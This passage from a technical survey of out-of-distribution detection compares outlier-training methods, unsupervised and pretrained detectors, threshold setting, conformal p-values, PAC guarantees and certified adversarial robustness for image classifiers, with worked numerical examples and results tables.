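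Better ID training can achieve much of the same improvement as training with outliers. On ImageNet-200, a network trained with RegMixup, which adds blends of two training images, reached an AUROC of 84.1% on near-OOD inputs and 90.8% on far-OOD inputs using the maximum softmax probability. These results are within a point of Outlier Exposure on near-OOD inputs and almost two points better on far-OOD inputs.

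### Larger and more detailed tasks

Wang and colleagues found a larger drop when they moved beyond small images. On CIFAR-10, Outlier Exposure raised the average AUROC over six test sets from 94.4% to 98.6%, with the maximum logit as the score and 300K Random Images as outliers. They then trained ResNet-50 networks on larger photographs, with outliers from either Places (scenes) or YFCC15M (about 15 million web photographs).

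For the bird, car and aircraft tests, the networks trained on some of a dataset's categories and had to reject the others. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for unfamiliar categories that are easy to tell from the known ones, and the second is for those that are hard to tell apart. All results are AUROCs averaged over five runs, with the maximum logit as the detection score.

| ID data and test | Ordinary training | Outlier Exposure with Places | Outlier Exposure with YFCC15M |
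|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, new categories | 80.3%, 75.1% | 82.4%, 75.6% | 79.4%, 72.6% |
| Birds, new species | 88.3%, 79.3% | 79.2%, 73.8% | 75.2%, 70.3% |
| Cars, new models | 94.0%, 82.2% | 91.0%, 78.7% | 84.0%, 71.3% |
| Aircraft, new types | 90.7%, 82.6% | 88.4%, 79.2% | 74.2%, 66.6% |
| ImageNet, corrupted images | 67.9% | 61.8% | 64.1% |
| ImageNet, artistic renderings | 86.7% | 80.5% | 82.0% |
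| Reported overall average | 82.7% | 78.9% | 71.5% |

The reported average for YFCC15M seems too low, since its ten individual results average 74.0%. This doesn't change the order of the three methods.

Scale is only part of the explanation. On ImageNet, the largest of these tasks, Outlier Exposure with scene photographs was slightly better than ordinary training at detecting new categories. It fell furthest behind ordinary training on birds. A photograph of a kitchen or a beach can teach a network to recognise inputs without birds, but not to tell an unfamiliar species from a known one. Two of the ten results count altered ImageNet photographs as outliers, although under most benchmarks the classifier should accept them. Without these two, ordinary training still leads, averaging 84.1% compared with 81.0% for Places and 74.2% for YFCC15M.

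Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between small and large benchmarks to the distance between training and test outliers. They found that detection got worse as this distance increased, using both $D$ and another measure. In the small benchmarks, the nearest neighbours of test outliers were usually training outliers, but in the large ones they often were not.

The correlation alone is weak evidence, because test sets far from the training outliers may be harder for other reasons. A stronger test keeps the ID and test data the same and changes only the training outliers. When Wang and colleagues replaced 300K Random Images with YFCC15M in the CIFAR-10 experiments, detection got worse. The table also supports their explanation by showing how much results on the same task differ between Places and YFCC15M as outlier sources.

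Distance explains why training outliers might not help, but not why a detector trained with them does worse than one trained without them. The drop in performance may come from forcing uniform predictions on images that share features with the ID data, which could weaken features that the classifier needs. Wang and colleagues did not isolate this effect, but they tested how well each network combines classification with rejection. They counted a decision as correct if the network accepted an input and classified it correctly, or rejected one that the classifier would get wrong. Averaged over all thresholds, the score was 0.658 for ordinary training and 0.611 for Outlier Exposure with YFCC15M.

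### A few labelled anomalies

Many systems work with records, such as payments or medical measurements, and have a few confirmed anomalies rather than a large collection of outliers. *ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) compared 30 methods on 57 datasets, most of them tables of measurements. Fourteen methods used no labels, nine were ordinary classifiers, and seven were semi-supervised methods, which combine labelled anomalies with unlabelled data. The last two groups are both supervised detectors in the sense used here, because they learn from known outliers.

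Han and colleagues varied the share of training anomalies that had labels. With 1% labelled, the median AUROC was 75.6% for semi-supervised methods and 60.8% for classifiers. With 5% labelled, the medians were 81.0% and 72.7%. Most semi-supervised methods needed only 1% of anomalies labelled to beat the best unsupervised method, while most classifiers needed 10%. In a training set with 500 anomalies, that would be 5 and 50 labelled examples, respectively.

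These tests favour supervised detectors because Han and colleagues split each dataset at random, so the labelled anomalies come from the same distribution as the test anomalies. A new kind of fraud or disease would be harder to detect. The unsupervised methods also trained on data that contained unlabelled anomalies, which is harder than learning from clean ID data.

To see when labels help, Han and colleagues fitted a model to the normal records in each dataset and used it to generate four types of anomaly:

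- **Local anomalies** have the same average as the normal data but a wider spread, so they look unusual only compared with their immediate neighbours.
- **Global anomalies** are spread evenly over a range slightly larger than that of the normal data.
- **Dependency anomalies** have a normal value for each measurement, but the usual relations between measurements are missing.
- **Clustered anomalies** form groups away from the normal data.

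Labels clearly helped with clustered anomalies, since a few examples show where the cluster is. For the other three types, the best unsupervised method beat most methods that used labels. The best detector for local anomalies was the local outlier factor, which compares the density of points around an input with the density around its neighbours. No method using labels beat it until more than half of the anomalies were labelled. Local anomalies lie in many directions, so training on a few examples may bias a detector towards the wrong regions, an effect already seen with small anomaly sets.

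The unsupervised methods had an advantage in this test, because Han and colleagues picked the best one for each type after seeing the results. Choosing a method without seeing the results is difficult, because none of the 14 unsupervised methods was significantly better than all the others across the 57 original datasets.

Labels also protect against some problems in the data. When Han and colleagues repeated every anomaly six times, the median AUROC of unsupervised methods fell by 16.4%, but that of supervised methods hardly changed. An unsupervised detector may treat a frequent anomaly as normal, while a label identifies it however often it occurs. With 5% of labels wrong, the median loss in AUROC was only 1.5% for semi-supervised methods and 1.9% for supervised methods.

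### How many outlier images are enough

For photographs, even a few random training outliers can be very informative. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* tested this on ImageNet-30, a benchmark of 30 ImageNet classes. Each experiment used one class as ID data and the other 29 as test outliers. The training outliers came from ImageNet-22K, without the ImageNet-1K classes. With only 64 of them, a binary classifier beat the best earlier results. On CIFAR-10, 128 outliers were enough to compete with the best unsupervised methods.

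Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) extended these experiments in *Exposing Outlier Exposure*. Their classifier needed about 256 outliers to beat the best earlier result on ImageNet-30. The number is higher than in the earlier paper mainly because a newer unsupervised method had raised the AUROC to beat from 85.7% to 91.6%. With the full outlier set, the classifier reached 97.7%.

So few images may be enough because each photograph contains information at several scales, from fine texture to overall layout. To test this, *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* blurred the 64 training outliers, which removes fine detail first. Even slight blurring made detection much worse. This supports the explanation, although blurring also gives the network a shortcut, because it can recognise the outliers more easily by their lack of detail.

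**Very few outliers.** Because a binary classifier can accept inputs far from all the ID data, both papers compared it with hypersphere classification, which maps ID inputs close to a central point and outliers away from it. If $\phi(x)$ is the network's output vector, an ID input contributes $\lVert\phi(x)\rVert^2$ to the loss, and an outlier contributes

$$-\log\big(1 - e^{-\lVert\phi(x)\rVert^2}\big).$$

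The squared length also serves as the outlier score. At a squared length of 0.1, the loss is 0.1 for an ID input and 2.35 for an outlier. At a squared length of 3, the loss is 3 for an ID input and 0.05 for an outlier. The detector accepts only a limited region around the centre, even if all the training outliers lie on one side.

In Liznerski and colleagues' experiments, hypersphere classification was better than a binary classifier with very few outliers. The classifier overtook it at about 8 outliers on CIFAR-10 and 32 on ImageNet-30. With many outliers, the two methods were almost equal.

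Liznerski and colleagues also searched for the best and worst single training outlier for ten ImageNet classes. The best gave an average AUROC of 79.3% with hypersphere classification and 75.5% with the binary classifier, while the worst gave 39.2% and 26.3%. The search used test results, so a developer could not choose the best image this way. The range shows how much a detector trained on one or two examples depends on luck. The worst outliers often had colours similar to those of the ID images.

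These results apply mainly to ordinary photographs with one category as ID data. When Liznerski and colleagues instead used one class as the outlier and all the others as ID data, the detectors needed more outliers. On the industrial photographs of MVTec AD, adding more random photographs made almost no difference, because they contain little information about what defects such as a scratch on a screw look like. Hypersphere classification reached only about 70%, compared with about 99% for a leading method that uses features from a pretrained network.

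**Pretrained networks.** CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, can detect outliers without further training. Liznerski and colleagues compared each image with the captions "a photo of a [ID class]" and "a photo of something". An image that fits the second caption better gets a high outlier score. The table shows AUROC with one class as ID data, and its last two columns show CLIP before and after training on ID images and outliers.

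| Dataset | Best unsupervised, no pretraining | Binary classifier with outliers, no pretraining | CLIP, no further training | CLIP, trained with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.3% | 96.1% | 98.5% | 99.6% |
| ImageNet-30 | 91.6% | 97.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Bird species | 59.0% | 84.1% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| Textures | 56.8% | 73.3% | 90.2% | 94.6% |
| Clothing | 86.3% | 86.4% | 89.0% | 94.7% |
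| Handwritten digits | 97.6% | 98.4% | 59.0% | 96.0% |

Training on outliers adds almost nothing to a pretrained model for birds and ImageNet photographs. It still helps with textures and clothing, and it is essential for digits, where CLIP alone does little better than guessing. CLIP's 400 million training images probably included many of the test categories, so its results do not show how well it would handle categories it had never seen.

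### Plant diseases and text

*Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, a 2026 study of apple leaves, comes closer to a practical application, and its results strongly favour outlier training. The ID data are photographs of healthy leaves and leaves with four diseases. All the networks started from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. The supervised methods used 1,600 training outliers from ImageNet-O, and WOODS used the mixed pool described earlier. The table shows AUROC on three other datasets.

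| Method | Training outliers | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | No | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% |
| Energy score | No | 51.6% | 77.7% | 40.4% |
| Separate yes-or-no output for each class | No | 75.1% | 84.4% | 79.4% |
| WOODS | Mixed pool | 77.7% | 87.4% | 76.2% |
| Outlier Exposure | Yes | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% |
| Energy training | Yes | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
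| Background class | Yes | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

The paper leaves the background class out of the ranking and treats it as an upper bound because it uses labelled outliers. But Outlier Exposure and energy training use the same 1,600 images with the same information, so the background class belongs in the comparison. Its large lead is surprising, since Bitterwolf and colleagues found little difference between a background class and Outlier Exposure under matched conditions. The lead may be due to the training procedures, because the network with a background class started again from the ImageNet weights, while Outlier Exposure fine-tuned the finished leaf classifier at a much lower learning rate.

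The nearly perfect scores also reflect an easy test, because a detector can reject cars, textures and flowers by recognising that they are not apple leaves. A leaf with an unfamiliar disease is the harder case for a grower, and none of the test sets contains one. The unsupervised baselines were weak. The study did not test the Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour score, and either might have separated cars from leaves without training on outliers.

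For text, the 2026 method AP-OOD can train with any number of outliers, including none. A developer can therefore compare supervised with unsupervised detection without changing the method, and see what each additional batch of outliers contributes.

### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that unsupervised scores do not measure whether an input comes from another distribution, a deeper problem that most of this comparison does not address. Better scores cannot recover information that the network never learned.

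In one experiment, a linear classifier was trained directly on the features of ID inputs and test outliers to estimate the best result that a score based on those features could achieve. A real detector could not be trained this way because it would need the test outliers in advance. The ID data were ImageNet-1K, and the outliers were photographs of other categories. Even with features from the largest version of DINOv2, a network pretrained on a very large image collection, the AUROC was below 95%.

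Much of the remaining error came from irrelevant features. When Li and colleagues used the test outliers to choose which directions in feature space to keep, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose by more than ten points on average. But the best directions for one outlier set made detection worse on others. A detector can therefore use training outliers to select features, but those features may be wrong for a different kind of outlier.

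More ID data does not solve the problem either. In another experiment, Li and colleagues used a Bayesian method that measures uncertainty about the last layer's weights. As the training set grew, this uncertainty shrank and detection got worse. The network had become more certain about how to tell its known classes apart, which does little to show whether an input belongs to any of them.

Li and colleagues extend the objection to outlier training. They point out that a network trained with Outlier Exposure can still predict only ID classes. They also trained a network with keyboards and porcupines as ID classes and a background class of cups and skyscrapers as outliers. It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but often accepted hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

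The objection is strongest against unsupervised scores. In tests of 14 networks trained on ImageNet-1K, scores based on logits missed more than 60% of outliers on average at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs. Still, unusual features often indicate another distribution, so unsupervised detectors reach AUROCs above 90% on many far-OOD tests.

The argument is weaker against supervised detectors. A discriminator or background class estimates the probability that an input is ID, as derived earlier, and this is the right quantity for separating ID inputs from the training outliers. The Outlier Exposure score also contains that probability, though mixed with uncertainty about the class. The limit on what fixed features can achieve also doesn't apply to a network that learns new features from outliers.

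The remaining issue is the choice of outliers. The experiment with keyboards and porcupines used only two outlier categories, so, like OD-test, it shows the weakness of narrow sets. The results with birds and cars are stronger evidence against outlier training, because their outlier sets were large and varied. Outlier training also reduces accuracy under covariate shift, a practical drawback that AUROC does not measure.

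### Which detector suits which situation

The table assumes that the developer will check the choice on validation outliers of a different kind from the training outliers.

| Situation | Detector to try first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Samples of the same outliers the system will meet | Binary discriminator or background class | Detection becomes ordinary classification |
| Broad, clean outliers from sources similar to the expected ones | Outlier Exposure or a background class combined with class probabilities | Outlier training had its clearest advantage here, as in the CIFAR near-OOD tests |
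| Broad outliers, but very different inputs expected in use | Nearest neighbours or another unsupervised score | Outlier Exposure lost to unsupervised detectors on far-OOD inputs for ImageNet-200 |
| Closely related ID classes, such as bird species, and only general photographs as outliers | Ordinary training with the maximum logit | General outliers made detection of new species worse |
| A few labelled anomalies that recur in similar forms | Semi-supervised method | It needs fewer labels than a classifier and still recognises frequent faults |
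| A few labelled anomalies that differ widely | Unsupervised method suited to the expected type | The labels cover too little of the possible range |
| ID data similar to what a large pretrained network has seen | Score from the pretrained network | Training outliers added almost nothing for ImageNet photographs |
| Unusual images, such as industrial products | Features from a pretrained network, with realistic defects if available | Random photographs contain little information about defects |
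| ID inputs whose appearance often changes | Unsupervised score on the existing classifier | Outlier Exposure can reduce accuracy on these inputs |

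## Setting the rejection threshold and testing it under attack

A developer has to choose a threshold to turn a score into a decision. The best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is and how common outliers are, neither of which AUROC reflects.

### Costs and the share of outliers

Suppose accepting an outlier is 20 times as bad as rejecting an ID input. Rejecting an input is then the better choice if its probability of being an outlier exceeds 1/21, or about 4.8%.

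A discriminator's output is this probability only if outliers are as common in use as they were in training. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, give the correction for a different share. If $p$ denotes the shares in training and $\tilde p$ those in use, the developer adds

$$\Delta = \log\frac{p(o)\,\tilde p(i)}{p(i)\,\tilde p(o)}$$

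to the logit of $p(i|x)$. With equal numbers in training and 1% outliers in use, $\Delta$ is $\log 99$, or 4.6. An input with an outlier probability of 0.9 before the correction has one of 0.083 afterwards, so the system should still reject it. An input at 0.8 drops to 0.039, and the system should accept it.

The correction assumes that the network's probabilities are accurate and that the test outliers resemble the training outliers. Developers can rarely count on either, so they usually set the threshold on held-out data, often choosing one that gives a fixed false-alarm rate (the share of ID inputs that the system rejects). A detection rate measured on held-out outliers applies only to outliers of that kind.

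Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when outliers are rare. For CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and colleagues measured false-alarm rates of 9.5% with Outlier Exposure and 34.9% without it, with thresholds set to catch 95% of outliers. At these rates, if 100 of 10,000 inputs are outliers, the detector catches 95 of them but also flags about 940 normal inputs with Outlier Exposure and about 3,455 without it.

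| | With Outlier Exposure | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Outliers rejected | 95 | 95 |
| ID inputs rejected | about 940 | about 3,455 |
| Share of rejections that are right | 9.2% | 2.7% |
| Total cost, if a missed outlier costs 20 false alarms | about 1,040 | about 3,555 |

Accepting everything would let all 100 outliers through, for a total loss of 2,000. At this threshold, the detector without Outlier Exposure is therefore worse than no detector. For half of the rejections to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1%.

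The same detectors look much better at the benchmark's ratio of one outlier to five in-distribution inputs, where two thirds of the rejections with Outlier Exposure would be correct.

### Conformal p-values

A threshold taken from a small held-out sample may be wrong by chance. Conformal p-values account for this, and they work with any detector. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) describes them as a statistical wrapper around an existing score. The procedure is short:

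1. Set aside some ID examples, called the calibration set, and train the detector on the rest.
2. Compute the outlier score of each of the $n$ calibration examples.
3. Compute the score of the new input, and count the calibration examples that score at least as high.
4. Add one to the count and divide by $n + 1$. The result is the p-value.
5. Reject the input if the p-value is at most $\alpha$, the false-alarm rate the developer will tolerate.

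For example, nine calibration examples might score 1.2, 1.5, 1.9, 2.0, 2.4, 2.6, 3.1, 3.3 and 4.0. If a new input scores 3.2, two of the calibration scores are higher, so its p-value is 3/10. An input that scores 50 has a p-value of 1/10, the lowest possible with nine examples. A test at the 5% level needs at least 19 calibration examples before it can reject anything, and a test at the 1% level needs at least 99.

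If the new input is ID, it is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, so it has a one in ten chance of coming first. In general, the probability of rejecting an ID input is at most $\alpha$, however poor the detector is. This requires only that the new input and the calibration examples are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this.

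The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets. With 19 calibration examples and a 5% level, the system rejects any input that scores higher than all of them. About one calibration set in seven would give an actual false-alarm rate above 10%. With 999 examples, the rate usually lies between 4.3% and 5.7%.

The guarantee also does not cover outliers. A detector that assigns random scores satisfies it but catches only 5% of outliers at the 5% level. A p-value of 0.05 does not mean that an input has a 5% chance of being ID. In the example with 10,000 inputs, a 5% level would produce about 495 false alarms.

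A system that processes inputs in batches can directly limit the share of its rejections that are wrong by using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The procedure sorts the $m$ p-values of a batch, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $k\alpha/m$, and rejects the inputs with the $k$ smallest p-values. The expected share of ID inputs among the rejections, called the false discovery rate, is then at most $\alpha$. The procedure needs a large calibration set when outliers are rare. For example, rejecting 95 of 10,000 inputs at a 10% false discovery rate requires all 95 p-values to be at most 0.00095, which is impossible with fewer than about 1,050 calibration examples.

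### Conformal tests with labelled outliers

A developer with labelled outliers can use a binary classifier's output as the score, and the guarantee still holds. But this may catch fewer outliers than using a one-class model, which learns from ID data alone. Liang, Sesia and Sun (2022), in *Integrative conformal p-values for powerful out-of-distribution testing with labeled outliers*, found that one-class models can do much better when the data have many dimensions and few examples are outliers.

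It is hard to know in advance which model will work best. But trying several and keeping the one that flags the most test inputs breaks the false-alarm guarantee, because with enough models, one will flag many ID inputs by chance. In simulations by Liang and colleagues, this pushed the false-alarm rate above its 10% limit.

Their integrative method avoids this problem when choosing a model. It first splits the ID data and the outliers into training and calibration parts, and trains a set of one-class and binary models. It then pools the new input with the ID calibration examples and picks the model that best separates this pool from the calibration outliers, measured by the difference between median scores. Swapping the new input with any ID calibration example wouldn't change the choice, so an ID input is still equally likely to take any rank among the ID calibration examples.

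The method uses the outliers a second time, to weight the evidence. It computes two preliminary p-values: $u_0$, which is low if the input looks unlike the ID data, and $u_1$, which is low if it looks unlike the known outliers. The ratio $u_0/u_1$ is lowest for inputs that differ from the ID data and resemble known outliers. The method computes the same ratio for every ID calibration example, and the new input's rank among them gives the final p-value.

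Suppose two inputs both have $u_0 = 0.04$. One resembles the known outliers and has $u_1 = 0.8$, so its ratio is 0.05. The other resembles neither group and has $u_1 = 0.1$, so its ratio is 0.4 and the test is less likely to reject it. The weighting thus makes the test more likely to reject familiar kinds of outlier than new ones. The limit on false alarms holds for any kind of outlier, because it depends only on the ID data.

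Liang and colleagues also derive an approximate condition for when the weighting helps. The average $u_1$ of ID inputs should be below $1/\log(n_1+1)$, where $n_1$ is the number of calibration outliers. With 50 calibration outliers, the limit is about 0.25. A developer can check the condition on held-out ID data.

In their main experiment, Liang and colleagues treated hamsters and guinea pigs as ID and eight other animals, such as wolves and chimpanzees, as outliers. The models used features from a network pretrained on ImageNet. They compared the integrative method with the best of six one-class models and the best of six binary models, both picked with knowledge of the results. One-class models did relatively well with few labelled outliers, while binary models did poorly when ID examples greatly outnumbered outliers. The integrative method caught a relatively large share of outliers in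 every setting and sometimes beat both.

Choosing one type of model in advance is risky because the better type varied across the other datasets. One-class models were better for recognising roses among other flowers, unless there were many labelled outliers. Binary models were better on medical records of thyroid disease and on mammography data, where the integrative method did not match the best binary model. In one simulation, the one-class models scored outliers as more typical than ID inputs, so a standard test could not detect anything. The integrative method can use the labelled outliers to detect this problem and reverse the score.

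In all these tests, the labelled outliers came from the same categories as the test outliers. The results show how to use relevant outliers well, but not how much worse the method would perform on new kinds of outliers.

### Guaranteeing the share of outliers caught

Conformal tests limit false alarms, but in a safety-critical system a missed outlier may matter more. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) shows how to set a threshold that catches a chosen share of outliers without labelled outliers. Its example is a survey of freshwater insects where some specimens belong to species absent from the classifier's training data. The method requires a clean ID sample, an unlabelled sample that includes outliers, and the share $\alpha$ of outliers in the second sample.

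Let $F_0(t)$, $F_a(t)$ and $F_m(t)$ be the shares of ID inputs, outliers and the mixed sample that score at most $t$. Since $F_m = (1-\alpha)F_0 + \alpha F_a$, the share of outliers missed at threshold $t$ is

$$F_a(t) = \frac{F_m(t) - (1-\alpha)F_0(t)}{\alpha}.$$

Suppose 10% of the mixed sample are outliers, and 95% of the ID sample and 86% of the mixed sample score below the threshold $t$. The estimated share of outliers missed is then $(0.86 - 0.9 \times 0.95)/0.1$, or 5%. The method picks the highest threshold that keeps this estimate within the chosen limit.

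Dividing by $\alpha$ magnifies sampling errors. If the mixed sample happened to give 87% instead of 86%, the estimate would be 15%. To miss at most a share $q + \epsilon$ of outliers with probability $1-\delta$, where $q$ is the limit given to the method, each sample needs more than

$$n = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{2}{1-\sqrt{1-\delta}}\;\Big(\frac{1}{\epsilon}\Big)^2\Big(\frac{2-\alpha}{\alpha}\Big)^2$$

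examples. To catch 90% of outliers with 95% confidence, setting $q$ and $\epsilon$ to 0.05, this is about 7,900 examples if half of the mixed sample are outliers, 315,000 if 10% are, and 35 million if 1% are.

The formula is conservative. In simulations with a target detection rate of 98% and 10,000 examples in each sample, Liu and colleagues caught on average 97.5% of outliers when the outlier share was 10%, and 93.2% when it was 1%. With 100 examples in each sample and an outlier share of 1%, they caught 71.0%.

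The guarantee holds even for a bad detector, but a bad detector raises more false alarms. In the journal version, *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2022), false-alarm rates on six standard datasets ranged from 0.06% to 85%.

The main practical difficulty is knowing $\alpha$. An overestimate preserves the guarantee as long as outliers tend to score higher than ID inputs, but it can cause many more false alarms. Overestimating $\alpha$ by up to one percentage point raised the false-alarm rate by as much as 24.6 points. The data alone don't determine $\alpha$, because any larger share of outliers also fits if some ID inputs are counted as outliers. Several estimators therefore look for the smallest share that fits, which may be too low to preserve the guarantee.

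The guarantee also assumes that future outliers come from the same distribution as those in the mixed sample, though their share may change. Liu and colleagues add that such a guarantee makes no sense against an adversary, who can choose inputs to get past the threshold.

### How a small change disguises an outlier

The attacks that ATOM trains against work because many pixel changes, each perhaps too small to see, add up to a large change in confidence. A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values. In a linear classifier where each value affects one class's logit with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, changing every value by 0.01 can raise that logit by about 3.1. If all ten classes had equal logits before, confidence in that class rises from 10% to 71%.

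Outlier Exposure does not prevent small changes to an outlier from making the network confident. Its loss penalizes confidence on the training outliers themselves, but confidence can still rise steeply on slightly altered versions of them. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) shows a photograph of a chimpanzee that a CIFAR-10 network trained with Outlier Exposure correctly treats as unfamiliar. After changes of at most 0.01 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, the network confidently assigned the photograph to a known class. Across CIFAR-100 images, such changes lowered the network's AUROC from 92.4% to 11.0%, which means the network was usually more confident on an altered outlier than on a real CIFAR-10 photograph.

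Training on attacked outliers, as ATOM does, can leave a network that only seems robust. If its output is flat around an outlier, the gradient there is zero and an attack that follows the gradient can't move, even though a confident region may be nearby. Meinke and colleagues therefore started their attacks from several points and combined different attack methods. Under these attacks, a retrained ATOM detector for CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of only 24.1% on house numbers.

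### What GOOD and ProoD prove

A certified detector comes with a proof that no change to an input within a given limit can raise the detector's confidence above a certain value. Bitterwolf and colleagues obtain such proofs for their method, GOOD, with interval bound propagation. This technique replaces each pixel value with the range of values an attacker could give it and carries those ranges through the network.

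Suppose a unit computes $2a - 3b$, with $a$ between 0.49 and 0.51 and $b$ between 0.29 and 0.31. Its highest possible value is $2 \times 0.51 - 3 \times 0.29$, or 0.15, and its lowest is 0.05. Repeating this for every layer gives limits on the differences between logits, and so an upper limit on the confidence. GOOD trains the network to make this limit low for outliers. For the chimpanzee, the limit guarantees that changing each pixel value by up to 0.01 cannot raise the confidence above 22.7%.

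Applying this loss to every training outlier worked well when house numbers were the ID data. Accuracy was 96.3%, and the guaranteed AUROC was at least 97.3% on all four test sets, even with changes of up to 0.03. The guaranteed AUROC is the AUROC if every outlier reaches its upper limit.

For CIFAR-10, the training outliers included pictures of ID classes, so the network could not lower its confidence on these without also lowering it on real ID inputs. AUROC on unaltered CIFAR-100 images fell to 70.0%. Applying the strict loss only to the 80% of outliers in each batch that were easiest to certify raised this AUROC to 85.6%, but reduced the guaranteed AUROC from 54.2% to 42.3%.

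ProoD, the method of Meinke and colleagues, certifies only a small discriminator, so the classifier can have any architecture. It combines the two using the formula derived earlier for the optimal Outlier Exposure prediction, which mixes the class probabilities with a uniform prediction, with weights set by $p(i|x)$.

Even if an attacker makes the classifier completely certain, the confidence cannot exceed $p(i|x)(K-1)/K + 1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. If the discriminator's certified upper limit on $p(i|x)$ is 0.3 and there are ten classes, the confidence is at most 0.37.

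Training treats ID inputs and outliers as equally common, which makes $p(i|x)$ low and can harm detection of unaltered outliers. ProoD therefore adds the shift $\Delta$ from the start of this section. For CIFAR-10 the shift was 3, which corresponds to assuming about 20 ID inputs for every outlier. This weakens the guarantee by raising a limit of 0.3 on $p(i|x)$ to 0.90, and the limit on the confidence from 0.37 to 0.91.

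The table shows results from Meinke and colleagues for CIFAR-10, with house numbers as test outliers and changes of up to 0.01. GOOD is the version that applies the strict loss to 80% of outliers.

| Detector | Classification accuracy | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, attacked | AUROC, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | 94.9% | 97.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GOOD | 87.4% | 90.8% | 76.8% | 43.4% |
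| ProoD's discriminator alone | none | 72.6% | 66.4% | 65.6% |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 98.3% | 54.1% | 53.3% |

ProoD matches Outlier Exposure in accuracy and ordinary detection, while GOOD loses more than seven points of accuracy. GOOD performed better under the actual attacks, but its guarantee is lower. ProoD's guarantee is weaker with more classes. Its guaranteed AUROC for CIFAR-100 was 19.7% on house numbers. The guaranteed AUROC was between 52.7% and 67.4% on four test sets when the ID data was nine groups of ImageNet animals.

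Neither method yields a useful guarantee at a practical threshold. Meinke and colleagues report that when a detector accepts 95% of ID inputs, no current method can prove a useful limit on the share of attacked outliers it accepts. The proofs also apply only to small changes to each pixel of an outlier, so they don't cover attacks that rotate the image, hide part of it, or alter ID inputs so that the system rejects them.

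Ordinary networks can become more confident as an input moves further from all the training data, for example when someone multiplies every pixel value by a growing number. Under a mild condition, ProoD's class probabilities provably approach $1/K$ instead, because the last layer of its discriminator has only negative weights.

More recent work mostly measures robustness without proving it. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) averages its results over six conditions, one without an attack and five with different attacks, and criticises earlier studies for using only one type of attack. An average can still hide a serious weakness that an attacker would exploit. For example, an AUROC of 95% in five conditions and 20% under one of the attacks gives an average of 82.5%.

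*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) tests detectors on OpenOOD's near and far outliers for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, using two attacks at increasing strengths. Its own method adds random noise to inputs and summarises the results over several samples, though using more than 25 samples helped little. More noise improved accuracy under attack but lowered it on unaltered inputs, a trade-off similar to those in GOOD and ProoD.

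### What to watch after release

**Drift in the ID data.** A new camera or a change of season can raise the scores of ID inputs. If ID scores follow a normal distribution and the threshold allows 5% false alarms, an upward shift of half a standard deviation raises the false alarm rate to 12.6%. The conformal guarantee also fails, because new inputs are no longer exchangeable with the old calibration examples. Recalibrating with recent ID inputs addresses both problems.

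The rejection rate alone does not show why it has risen. If 1% of inputs are outliers, a system with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate rejects 5.9% of its inputs. The shift above would raise this to 13.4%, but so would an increase in the share of outliers to about 9%. Someone has to label a sample of the rejected inputs to find out which has happened.

**Outliers in the calibration set.** A calibration set drawn from recent inputs may include outliers, which make the test reject too few new outliers. Suppose ten of 999 calibration examples are outliers with very high scores. A new outlier that scores above every ID example but below those ten has a p-value of 11/1000, so a test at the 1% level accepts it. Developers should inspect the highest-scoring calibration examples and remove only confirmed outliers, because removing unusual ID examples would raise the false-alarm rate.

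If only the share of outliers changes, the false-alarm and detection rates stay the same, but the share of rejections that are correct changes, and so does the threshold with the lowest expected loss. A new kind of outlier is harder to notice because the system may accept it. In the example with 10,000 inputs and Outlier Exposure, only 5 of about 8,965 accepted inputs are outliers, so a random check of 100 would find an outlier about 5% of the time. Regularly feeding the system known outliers of various kinds is a more practical test.

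**Reusing rejected inputs.** Training on all rejected inputs as outliers would teach the detector to reject even more of the unusual ID inputs, because 91% of the rejected inputs in the same example are ID. Methods for mixed pools, such as WOODS, do not fully solve this, because they assume that the pool's ID inputs are typical, and the detector rejected these because they looked unusual. A random sample of all inputs suits those methods better, and it also contains some of the outliers that the detector missed.

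Rejected inputs that people have confirmed as outliers are useful for training the next version of the detector. Some of them, including whole categories where possible, should stay out of training so they can be used to test it. Retraining changes the scores, so the new detector needs a new threshold, set on ID examples it has not trained on.
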